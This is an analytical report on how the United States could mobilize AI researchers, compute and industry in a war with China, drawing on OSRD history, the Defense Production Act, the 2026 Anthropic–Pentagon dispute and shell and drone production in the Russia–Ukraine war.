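OSRD's contracts affected where Americans did research for decades after the war. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) use data on all OSRD-funded inventions, including about 3,000 patents, to compare places and technology fields that received a lot of this work with those that received little. Patenting in the places that received more of the work pulled ahead after the war and stayed ahead until at least the 1970s. High-tech employment and the founding of new companies also increased there, probably because researchers and companies gathered where others already were.

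The contracts may not have caused all of this. OSRD deliberately chose the strongest institutions, with ten states receiving 90% of the money, and some of these places might have pulled ahead anyway. Frontier AI is already concentrated in a few companies, most of them around San Francisco, so wartime contracts would probably reinforce that concentration rather than create new centers. Because the effect builds over decades, it is also little evidence of how AI would progress during a war or in the few years after it.

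War also cuts scientists off from each other. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies the separation of scientists from 1914 to 1926, during the First World War and the boycott that followed, in which Allied scientists excluded colleagues from Germany and its partners. Scientists cited recent foreign work less, and the titles of papers from the two sides became less similar. In an early version of the study, the boycott roughly doubled how much scientists neglected enemy work in their citations.

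To find out whether this did any harm, Iaria and colleagues compare scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with scientists who had relied on the best research from their own country. This comparison removes any effect the war had on both groups equally. After 1914, the scientists who had relied on foreign work fell behind the others, producing less research that led to Nobel nominations and introducing fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. The study would overstate the effect if fields that relied more on foreign research also lost more people or money at home.

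The result applies only partly to AI. Leading American developers already keep most of their methods secret, so a war would interrupt less sharing than it did among physicists in 1914. Chinese developers have been more open, and American researchers have adopted some of their techniques, such as a reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek published in 2024. But the most important channel for ideas today is probably people who move between the two countries, rather than papers.

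### Who does frontier AI work

Contributor lists in developers' technical reports give a rough idea of how many people build a frontier model. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 credits just under 300 people, while Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000. Google's list surely includes many who spent only part of their time on the model.

About 10,000 people probably do frontier AI work in the United States, with a plausible range of 5,000 to 15,000. This estimate assumes that each of the five best-supplied developers has 1,000 to 3,000 people who design, train and test models or run the systems that train them. It excludes sales staff, lawyers and chip designers. Far fewer people, perhaps several hundred, could lead a large training run.

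A large share of AI researchers in the United States come from China. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among top researchers working at American institutions, 38% earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A leaked list of 44 members of Meta's superintelligence team, which circulated in July 2025, suggested that half came from China and three quarters were immigrants.

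Based on these figures, an estimated 25% to 40% of frontier staff, or 2,500 to 4,000 people, were born in China. Citizenship is harder to estimate because neither source records it. If 65% of the staff were born abroad and a third of those have become citizens, then about 43%, or 4,300 people, are foreign nationals. Each assumption could easily be off by ten percentage points.

### Clearances, the draft and commissions

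Under a 1995 executive order, only US citizens can hold a security clearance. Agencies can give a foreigner with rare skills limited access to some secret material, but they seldom do. Naturalized citizens are eligible, but investigators consider their relatives and property abroad. During a war with China, these ties would count heavily against many Chinese-born staff. A full investigation for top-secret access often takes more than six months, but interim clearances can come within weeks.

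The US government was more flexible in the 1940s. Enrico Fermi, who directed the first chain reaction in December 1942, was a citizen of Italy, which was at war with the United States. But Fermi had fled a hostile regime, and officials were much less trusting once China became the enemy. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, had worked on secret American projects throughout the Second World War and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the government withdrew his clearance and then kept him from leaving for five years. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile program. How the United States treats Chinese-born researchers could therefore matter to both sides. Some researchers might also choose to leave, as many Russian programmers did in 2022.

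An ordinary draft would take few frontier researchers. The United States has had no draft since 1973, and reviving it would require an act of Congress. Men register between the ages of 18 and 25, so most experienced researchers are probably too old, and men on student or work visas are exempt. But Congress could raise the age limit, as it did within two weeks of Pearl Harbor, when it extended the draft to men up to 44. The government stopped granting new occupational deferments in 1970, but the law still lets the president defer people whose research is necessary to the national interest. An administration that wanted AI companies to keep working would almost certainly use that power.

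The Army has already tried direct commissions. In June 2025 it made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. They skipped the usual basic training and kept their civilian jobs, and the Army expected about 120 hours of service a year from each. Delo's survey suggests that this is a better way to use experts than drafting them. But at 120 hours each, the four together add up to about a quarter of one full-time worker. The unit shows how quickly the Army can relax its rules, but it is little evidence of how the Army would move thousands of people.

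### How fast AI researchers could move

Most AI researchers would not have to move, because a government could follow OSRD's example and pay their employers to put them on war projects. They would keep the same colleagues and computers. Only secret work would require clearances and secure buildings.

The estimates below assume a long war with China, 10,000 frontier staff, cooperative employers and the current citizenship rule. They also assume that a fifth of eligible citizens would refuse secret work or fail the background investigation.

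| Time after the decision | Staff on war work of any kind | Of these, cleared for secret work | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 500–1,000 | 100–300 | Few people already have clearances, and projects need defining |
| 6 months | 3,000–5,000 | 1,500–2,500 | Investigations and secure workplaces |
| 18 months | 6,000–8,000 | 3,500–4,500 | Citizenship and refusals |

The upper figure for 18 months comes from OSRD, which took 16 months to involve 78% of top physicists. That was before the United States entered the war, so the estimate could be too low. But the 78% counts anyone who had taken part in a project, and physicists in 1940 had strong reasons to join, since the government offered research money they could not get elsewhere. AI researchers already have well-funded employers, and some object to military work. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a protest against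 a Pentagon contract to analyze drone video, and Google let the contract expire. A major war would change many objectors' minds, though probably not all.

If the government barred Chinese-born staff from frontier laboratories, it could remove 2,500 to 4,000 people within days, several times as many as it could bring into war work in the first month. American AI research could therefore lose staff early in a war with China.

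The kind of work researchers were assigned would also matter. OSRD mostly turned existing knowledge into weapons, and a wartime government would probably want AI researchers to do the same, by building models that can plan supply lines, find weaknesses in enemy networks or control drones. Moving half of the frontier staff to such projects would leave fewer people to develop the next generation of models, at least until AI systems can do that work.

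### How far AI can replace researchers

This is already happening at Anthropic, where the company's model Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. Daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

That does not make research 45 times faster. Suppose, for illustration, that writing code once took a third of a researcher's time and now takes almost none. The researcher would finish projects only about 1.5 times as fast, because choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results would take as long as before.

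Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads is more relevant to a shortage of researchers. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If people would otherwise have led that work, and supervision takes little time, the same staff can now support about 1.35 times as much research, or the company could lose about a quarter of its researchers and still do as much as it did in February.

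Claude leads a quarter of the work, which is close to the low estimate for the share of staff who are Chinese-born, so AI could already make up for much of the volume of work lost without them. It might not make up for the quality, because the losses would include some of the best researchers and the work Claude leads is probably the easiest to hand over. But Claude's share rose to that level from almost nothing in six months, so an estimate made in late 2026 will not hold for a war that starts in 2028.

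AI agents would also change how a secret program could work. They don't need visas and can't be drafted, and a few hundred cleared researchers could direct thousands of them inside a secure data center. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, had to hire hundreds of thousands of people to keep 125,000 at work. A secret AI program could get much of its research labor by taking over chips, but chips running research agents couldn't also be used to train models or serve the military.

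## Emergency powers over industry and AI companies

In peacetime the US government usually gets what it wants from an AI company by signing a contract, as OSRD did with universities. In a war it might also need to force an unwilling company to cooperate, or to serve the military before its other customers. The main law that allows both is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. Three of its original seven titles remain in force.

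### What the Defense Production Act allows

Title I covers existing capacity, and its everyday tool is the rated order. An agency marks a contract with a rating, and the company must fill it before its unrated orders. The company also passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so the rating on an order for servers also applies to the order for their power supplies. The two grades are DO, for ordinary defense orders, and DX, for a short list of top programs. The Pentagon rates roughly 300,000 orders a year. Like the War Production Board's ratings in 1942, these ratings don't limit total orders.

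A Commerce Department regulation, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, lists the grounds for refusing a rated order. A company must refuse a delivery date it can't meet, but it has to offer the earliest date it can. It may refuse an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item or service. It may also refuse if it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that these optional refusals hold only "unless Commerce directs otherwise," so the government can remove them. A willful violation can bring a $10,000 fine, which is trivial for a large company, but its executives could also face up to a year in prison.

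Title I also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. Under Commerce's rules, an allocation order can take several forms. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders. A directive requires it to take or stop an action. An allotment caps how much of an item anyone may use for a given purpose. Commerce could, for example, make a cloud company keep a fifth of its accelerators free for the military, or limit how many accelerators run consumer chatbots.

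The rules reserve allocation for shortages that ratings can't solve, and no company should have to give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. That second condition would make it harder for a government to move most of the country's chips to one laboratory. During the Korean War, the government rationed aluminum and copper through allocation. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court, has documented that presidents have barely used the power since.

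Title III pays for new capacity through loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), purchases and subsidies above $50 million for one shortfall need an act of Congress, but presidents can waive this requirement in an emergency and regularly do. The money must go to businesses in the United States or Canada, or in some circumstances Australia or the United Kingdom, so it couldn't pay for a memory plant in South Korea.

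Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the DPA since fiscal year 2020, of which $10 billion was for the pandemic. AI companies are investing nearly $1 trillion a year, so that total would cover about five days of their spending. The Pentagon's $30.4 billion request for fiscal 2027 would cover about eleven days. Title III could still matter for plants that private investors won't build, such as a spare packaging line that makes sense only if Taiwan is cut off.

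Title VII, the part already used on AI, lets the government demand information from companies. A 2023 order by President Biden used it to require developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). President Trump later withdrew the order. Title VII also permits voluntary agreements, in which competitors coordinate production with protection from antitrust law. In a war, AI developers could use one to pool chips or plan a joint training run.

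### The steel seizure of 1952

None of these titles lets the president take over a company. The original act included a power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. President Truman considered that power too slow in April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War. On April 8 he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. He cited no statute, only his powers as president and commander in chief.

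The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The government gave the mills back after 55 days, and the workers then struck for more than seven weeks. Justice Robert Jackson, whose opinion later courts have relied on most, reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when Congress has rejected it. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it.

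By this reasoning, a president would start from a strong legal position when giving orders to a data center under Title I, but from a weak one when seizing an AI laboratory without authority from Congress. Even the Korean War did not change that in 1952. But Congress can grant new powers quickly, as it did when it passed the First War Powers Act eleven days after Pearl Harbor.

Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, the president can still seize a plant whose owner refuses a government order for goods meant exclusively for the armed forces. The act covers articles and materials, which would include servers but less clearly access to an AI model.

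### What happened during Covid-19

The pandemic was the biggest test of the DPA in decades. On March 27, 2020, President Trump ordered his health secretary to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators. GM was already working on them with Ventec, a small company with a finished design. The government signed a contract for 30,000 machines on April 8. GM finished them around the end of August, about five months after the order, even though the product was proven and GM was willing to make it.

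Officials also blocked some exports of masks and gloves, and put priority ratings on vaccine contracts. The ratings worked, but they caused shortages for other patients. In December 2020 Horizon ran short of its eye-disease drug Tepezza because its contract manufacturer had to make room for Covid vaccines. The shortage lasted into the spring. A rated order for AI would similarly leave other users short of chips, perhaps including a rival developer halfway through a training run.

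The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which received much of the DPA authority, said afterwards that it might not have had enough trained staff to manage it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Very few officials know how to schedule work on a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, so a government that allocated compute would depend on the companies' engineers to carry out its orders.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

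The first serious threat to use the DPA's compulsory powers on an AI developer came in peacetime, over the terms of a contract. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon accepted terms that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

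In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to agree. He warned that he would invoke the DPA if it did not. Anthropic refused on February 26.

The government cut Anthropic off instead of carrying out Hegseth's DPA threat. Trump used social media to order all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government keep a supplier out of its systems. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Huamani's *Judge* (2026). Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as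 practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label, then ruled on August 27 that it was unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after applying the label, which made a real fear of sabotage hard to believe. Government lawyers had argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon can't inspect them as it would hardware. If courts accepted that argument in general, the Pentagon could exclude almost any model on national security grounds.

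The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on September 25. It voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk.

The September ruling kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, while the August judgment struck down the designation under the other law. Anthropic said it was considering further review of the September ruling, and Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's August decision. The March order gave the Pentagon until September 2 to remove Claude, so it was supposed to have finished before the appeals court ruled.

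### Four demands on an AI company

Because Hegseth never issued a DPA order, neither court decided what the act can force an AI developer to do. The dispute is still useful for working out what a wartime government could demand and how a company might resist.

The government could most easily defend a demand for priority access to a model that a company already sells. It would place a rated order and move ahead of other customers. Rozenshtein calls this authority well established and notes that agencies regularly use it for software and IT services. The company's best reply would be that the government must accept the company's regular terms, including its limits on use. An unreleased model would be harder to get, because a company that used its strongest model only internally could cite the own-use exception, at least until Commerce overrode it. That exception might matter a good deal in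 a war, because the leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell.

Allocating a company's computing power would go further. Nobody has tried this with a data center, so the argument for it has to rest on the statute. The government would point out that the law covers facilities and services, terms that fit a data center fairly closely, and that Congress left the conditions to the president. Companies could reply that presidents have hardly used the power in the past seventy years. They could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims vast economic power. The Supreme Court recently used that doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

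In a major war, the government would probably win a case about a limited set-aside. An order to hand over nearly all of a company's chips for a year would look much more like the steel seizure, and the owner could also claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The own-use rule would also matter if the government tried rated orders before allocation. Cloud companies could hardly refuse a rated order for accelerators, because they rent them out every day, but a developer that rented out no chips could refuse at first. SpaceXAI could not make that argument about the capacity it has rented to Anthropic.

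The demand Hegseth actually made, to remove contract limits, is the one on which the law is most evenly balanced. The government could argue that Claude is the same product with or without usage restrictions, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could argue that the restrictions are part of what it sells and that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude. It could also cite the rule on regular terms of sale. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who has analyzed how the DPA applies to AI, thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause slightly favors the government.

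Lin's judgment would give a company only limited protection against a DPA order. It protects Anthropic from punishment for its views, but an order that applied to every developer alike would not obviously punish anyone. The government may not need to win in court, because it can buy from another company, as it did from OpenAI. The government would have more reason to use compulsion if one company had a model that its competitors couldn't match.

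An order to retrain a model so that it no longer refused certain tasks is the demand a company would have the best chance of defeating. The government could cite the DPA's definition of services, which includes developing a critical technology item. The company would answer that a retrained model is a new product. Baker argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted to make companies supply things they don't ordinarily make, although some federal agencies have read the law more broadly.

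The FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones are a partial precedent. A magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the FBI was asking for authority Congress had chosen not to give. But the FBI was relying on a general law about court orders, while the DPA expressly grants power to compel, so the government's case would be stronger under the DPA. Forced retraining also raises a free speech question. If a developer's training choices are a form of expression, the government would be forcing it to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has treated some algorithmic choices as protected speech but has not decided how far that protection extends.

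A company that received any of these orders would probably comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary block, which can come within days. Judges would likely be slower to grant one during a war. The threat of an order may also be enough to make a company comply. Other leading developers had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before Hegseth's deadline passed.

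### Grid equipment, munitions and fuel in 2026

During the dispute over Claude, the administration was using other parts of the DPA for energy and weapons. The energy money comes from $1 billion that Congress put into the July 2025 budget law, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). In April 2026 Trump issued formal findings that natural gas capacity, grid equipment and other energy supplies were essential to national defense, which made them eligible for Title III money.

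| Project | DPA money announced |
| --- | --- |
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | up to $425 million |
| Refineries | up to $150 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | up to $75 million |
| Power lines in Virginia and West Virginia | up to $50 million |
| Gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |

The refinery figure comes from the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), and the others come from Roll Call. On October 23, Jeyaretnam (2026) reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* that Trump had also officially found that shortfalls in energy production were a defense risk. The administration expects its spending to raise refinery output and lower fuel prices, but experts CBS News interviewed were skeptical.

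The grid project is the most relevant to AI. Trump's finding covers power lines, conductors and transformers, which are in short supply. The Virginia project should take two years and add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity, less than a third of what a one-gigawatt data center draws. Its price is low enough that money is not the main obstacle. Roll Call also reports that several of the projects were in places with close midterm races, and that Republican candidates or officials appeared at the announcements. A president can evidently interpret "national defense" very broadly, and a wartime president could easily include AI data centers.

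For munitions, Trump used a different part of the law. The war with Iran had strained American stocks, including interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). In a June 11 memorandum to Hegseth, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*, he said conditions existed that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense." The law's clause on voluntary agreements uses the same wording, so the purpose was probably to let weapons makers coordinate.

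### Whether the DPA will still be in force

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. The latest expiry date was September 30, 2026, but a stopgap funding law moved it to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed that law on September 2. Although it extends the government's power to demand weapons, it also bars the Pentagon from using the stopgap money to start new production or to raise output above fiscal 2026 rates, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

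A longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would extend the law to September 2031, but it has stalled. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in the spring, and the wtfvote.us tracker *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists its placement on the House calendar as the latest action. The Senate had no matching bill as of August. H.R. 7688 would allow priority orders only in response to a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit might have complicated Hegseth's threat in February, but it would hardly restrain a wartime president, who could declare an emergency the same day.

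A lapse in the DPA would be inconvenient rather than disastrous. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times and let it lapse twice in the past forty years, most recently in October and November 2025. The earlier lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, so the United States fought the Gulf War without the act's main powers. It gave its orders priority under the Selective Service Act and other laws instead.

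### The Netherlands and China

Other governments also have powers over companies in the AI supply chain. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to take partial control of Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by China's Wingtech. The order let the economy minister block or reverse company decisions for a year. A Dutch court separately suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive.

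The Dutch order took effect at once, but it gave the minister no control over Nexperia's factory in China, which packaged most of the company's chips. On October 4 China banned exports from that factory. The chips were simple and cheap, but carmakers around the world needed them, and Honda had to stop production at a plant in Mexico. The Netherlands suspended its order on November 19, after seven weeks. It had full legal authority over Nexperia's headquarters but couldn't make the company deliver chips. Washington would have the same problem with Nvidia, which relies on fabs in Taiwan.

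China's emergency powers are broader than those of the United States or the Netherlands. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law, in force since July 2010, the legislature's standing committee decides whether to mobilize. If a direct threat demands an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can act first and report afterwards. Officials can then requisition equipment and buildings from companies and individuals, compensate the owners later, and control sectors such as telecommunications and energy. The state can also require men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform defense duties, and these age ranges include nearly every AI researcher in China.

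China has never ordered a national mobilization under this law, so there is no record of how well it would work. A company such as Alibaba would have little chance of stopping a requisition in court, and the Chinese government could probably redirect its data centers faster than the US government could redirect Amazon's. But China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so it would have far less to redirect than the United States.

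### How quickly each power takes effect

The estimates below are for the United States in a major war. They assume that companies obey orders while challenging them in court, that officials have already decided what they want, and that the DPA or a substitute is in force.

| Power | Time until it binds a company | Time until it changes what the military or AI developers have |
| --- | --- | --- |
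| Rated order for an existing model | Days, and at most 10–15 working days to answer | Days |
| Removal of contract limits | Days | Days, unless a court blocks it |
| Allocation of computing power | 2–6 weeks | 1–3 months |
| Forced retraining | Days to weeks | 2–6 months |
| Voluntary agreement among competitors | 2–5 months | 3–12 months |
| Title III finance | 1–6 months | 2 years or more for plants and power lines |

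The rated-order deadlines come from Commerce's regulation. The upper figure for a voluntary agreement is based on the pandemic, when the government took about five months to complete one with medical suppliers. The allocation figures are the least certain, because no current official has experience with an allocation order. The finance estimate is based on the Virginia power lines and on Willow Run, which took about three years to reach full output. Funding can raise output faster when a factory already exists. In April 2020, for example, the Pentagon gave mask makers $133 million to add 39 million masks within 90 days.

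Courts work on a similar timescale. The Supreme Court ended Truman's seizure of the steel mills after 55 days, but Anthropic waited six months for Judge Lin's judgment and seven for the appeals court's ruling. The wars in RAND's scenarios last three to eight months. A company with a sound legal case might not win until the war was nearly over, unless a judge temporarily blocked the government's action in the first days.

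## Russia and Ukraine since 2022

Emergency powers help only if factories can fill the orders. Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, which began in February 2022, is the best recent evidence of how fast modern industry can fill them, because the United States and Europe set public targets for artillery shell production and Ukraine built a drone industry from almost nothing. Russia is also the closest example of a major military power trying to develop AI during a large war.

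### Shells and drones by the numbers

The US Army was getting about 14,000 155 mm shells, NATO's standard artillery round, a month before the invasion and aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025. In March 2026 it was getting 36,000, which amounts to doubling about every three years, according to a Pentagon inspector general's report quoted in Altman (2026), *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*. All of the growth came before the fall of 2024, when the Army had already announced a rate of 40,000 a month. Minadeo (2025), in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*, reported that the rate had not changed in nearly a year. The lower figure for 2026 could be a real drop or a different way of counting.

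European figures are harder to interpret because officials often quote capacity rather than output. *ASAP* (2023), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, puts the EU's starting capacity at no more than 230,000 shells a year. Army Recognition puts it at 1 million by January 2024, with a target of 2 million by the end of 2025. The EU's defense commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said in February 2026 that Europe was making more than 2 million a year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). But Polskie Radio's *Europe's 155mm shell output seen hitting 2 million in 2027* (2025) cites a Polish newspaper's forecast that Europe would not reach 2 million until 2027. If 230,000 is a fair figure for early 2022, production doubled about every 15 months by Kubilius's account, or about every 20 months by the newspaper's forecast.

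Ukrainian drone production grew faster. The totals in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* imply that output doubled every ten months between 2023 and 2025. In April, the defense ministry confirmed the 2025 total and the plan for 2026, according to *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (Wall, 2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian companies produce 1.7 mln drones in 2024 against 1,200 in 2022* (2025) gives a narrower official count, which leaves out drones that charities and military units ordered themselves and puts 2023 output at only 415,030.

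| | US shells per month | European shells per year | Ukrainian drones per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the war | 14,000 | 230,000 (capacity) | very few |
| 2023 | 28,000 | | 800,000 |
| 2024 | 40,000 | 1 million (capacity) | 2.2 million |
| 2025 | 40,000 | | at least 4 million |
| 2026 | 36,000 | more than 2 million (Kubilius) | 7 million (planned) |
| Target | 100,000 by October 2025 | 2 million by end of 2025 | |

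The US figure for 2023 comes from Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*. Only drone production grew as fast as American aircraft production in the Second World War, which doubled about once a year.

Russia put far more of its economy into the war than NATO countries did. Bruegel estimates that Russian tank production rose from 40 a month in late 2022 to more than 130 in the summer of 2024, which is a doubling roughly every year. However, most of these were refurbished Soviet tanks from storage, so the figure mainly measures how fast Russia could refurbish tanks it already had.

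### Why shells were slow

A shell needs a forged steel body, an explosive filling and a propelling charge, each made in a different kind of specialized plant. The Army's acquisition chief said the only way to get more shells was to build new factories and equip them with advanced machine tools, according to Defense Daily.

In November 2022 the Army hired General Dynamics to set up a plant in Mesquite, Texas, that would make 30,000 shell bodies a month. The company adapted available machinery designed for an older, shorter shell because officials expected that to be faster than ordering new machines. By March 2026 the plant had cost $469 million and had not made one shell body that met the Army's specifications.

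Two of the three older plants also missed their targets. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) reports monthly output of 15,000 shell bodies at Scranton against a target of 35,000, about 10,000 at a Canadian plant against a target of 15,000, and 21,000 at Wilkes-Barre, which met its target. Together the plants made about 46,000 bodies a month, but the Army was getting only 36,000 complete rounds, so something later in the process was probably limiting output as well. It may have been the propelling charge, which needs high-grade nitrocellulose that the United States imports. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it quickly became the limiting factor as the Army tried to expand production.

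The U.S. Army spent $4.5 billion on shell production between February 2022 and September 2025 (Vandiver, 2026), so money was not the main problem. The United States sent Ukraine more than 3 million shells. Replacing them at the March 2026 production rate would take about seven years.

In Europe, manufacturers also worried about what would happen after the war. Kubilius complained in December 2024 that governments had not signed enough long-term contracts (Diakonov, *EU to increase artillery shell production to 2 million in 2025*, 2024). In November 2026 the German company Rheinmetall cut its planned output from 1.5 million shells a year to about 1 million (Großwald, *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall's shell plan*, 2026). Its planned plant in Ukraine faces shutdown after more than two and a half years without producing a shell (GAU, *Rheinmetall's planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown*,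 2026). France also ordered its main plant in November 2026 to expand from 60,000 to 150,000 shells a year, but the expansion is not due to be finished until 2029 (Großwald, *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year*, 2026).

### Why drones were fast

Most Ukrainian drones are small FPV ("first-person view") aircraft, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. They use much the same motors, batteries, cameras and radio parts as hobby drones, and OSW's *Game of drones* (2025) describes volunteers assembling them in home workshops. It also counts 41 new companies in Ukraine's aircraft industry in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024. With so many small producers, one Russian missile could not stop much of the output.

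Ukraine's government also introduced a simplified purchasing procedure in March 2023, and since June 2025 some brigades have ordered FPV drones directly from approved manufacturers through an online platform. Designs could therefore change within months as Russian jamming improved. But this also led to a confusing variety of equipment, with Ukraine's drone branch using more than 250 models. When the government tried to impose technical standards in December 2024, the paperwork delayed deliveries. Individual drones also aren't very effective. OSW cites an estimate that 60–80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their target.

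Ukraine was eventually able to build more drones than it could afford. In June 2025 President Zelensky said that the country could make about 8 million a year but lacked the money, according to Janes. By 2026 he put capacity at 10 million, TechRadar reported in *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*. American shell production, by contrast, was limited by factory capacity rather than money.

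The drone boom depended on Chinese factories. China made 98% of the drones in the lightest class that Ukraine imported in 2024. Ukrainian manufacturers supplied only 25% of the flight controllers and 14% of the electric motors for the country's FPV drones. Many Chinese goods came through third countries, especially Poland, whose drone exports to Ukraine rose from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024.

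AI accelerators are much more like artillery shells than drones, because a few specialized plants make each essential part. Adapting existing models to military tasks is more like building drones, since many small teams can do it with hardware they can already get. But Ukraine and Russia both bought drone parts from China, which was at war with neither. In a war between the United States and China, no third country could supply advanced chips on that scale.

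### Russia's AI sector before the invasion

Russia was already far behind in AI in 2021. Its federal AI program for 2021–2024 had a planned budget of about 30 billion rubles, roughly $400 million, while Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI alone in 2019. Russia's best chip factories used manufacturing processes that leading companies had introduced in the early 2000s, so Russian designers of modern processors relied on TSMC to make their chips.

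Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, had three supercomputers on the November 2021 list of the world's 500 fastest, with about 3,800 Nvidia A100 accelerators between them. It used 800 of these for 65 days to train YaLM 100B, a language model with 100 billion parameters, which it released in June 2022. OpenAI had published GPT-3, a larger model, two years earlier.

### What the war changed

American export controls cut off legal supplies of advanced chips within days of the invasion. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia, and TSMC stopped making Russian-designed processors. Smuggling replaced some of the lost supply. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 Dell AI servers to Russia between April and August of that year, for about $300 million. With eight accelerators in each server, the shipments contained about 8,900 chips. That is more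 than twice as many as Yandex's three supercomputers contain, and the smuggled chips were of a newer generation. The declared price, about $270,000 per server, is not obviously higher than what Western customers paid, but a company that depends on middlemen could hardly plan a cluster of 100,000 accelerators.

Russia also lost IT workers. Its digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 of them, a tenth of the total, had left that year and were still abroad. The government had tried to keep IT workers in the country with draft deferments, tax breaks and cheap mortgages, and it exempted many of them from the mobilization of September 2022. Nobody has published a reliable count of the AI workers among those who left.

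Yandex split up in 2024, when its Dutch parent company sold the Russian business for about $5.4 billion and kept a cloud business with around 1,300 employees, now called Nebius. In September 2025 Nebius signed a contract worth at least $17.4 billion to supply Microsoft with AI computing power, so some of the people who might have built data centers in Russia are now building them for American companies.

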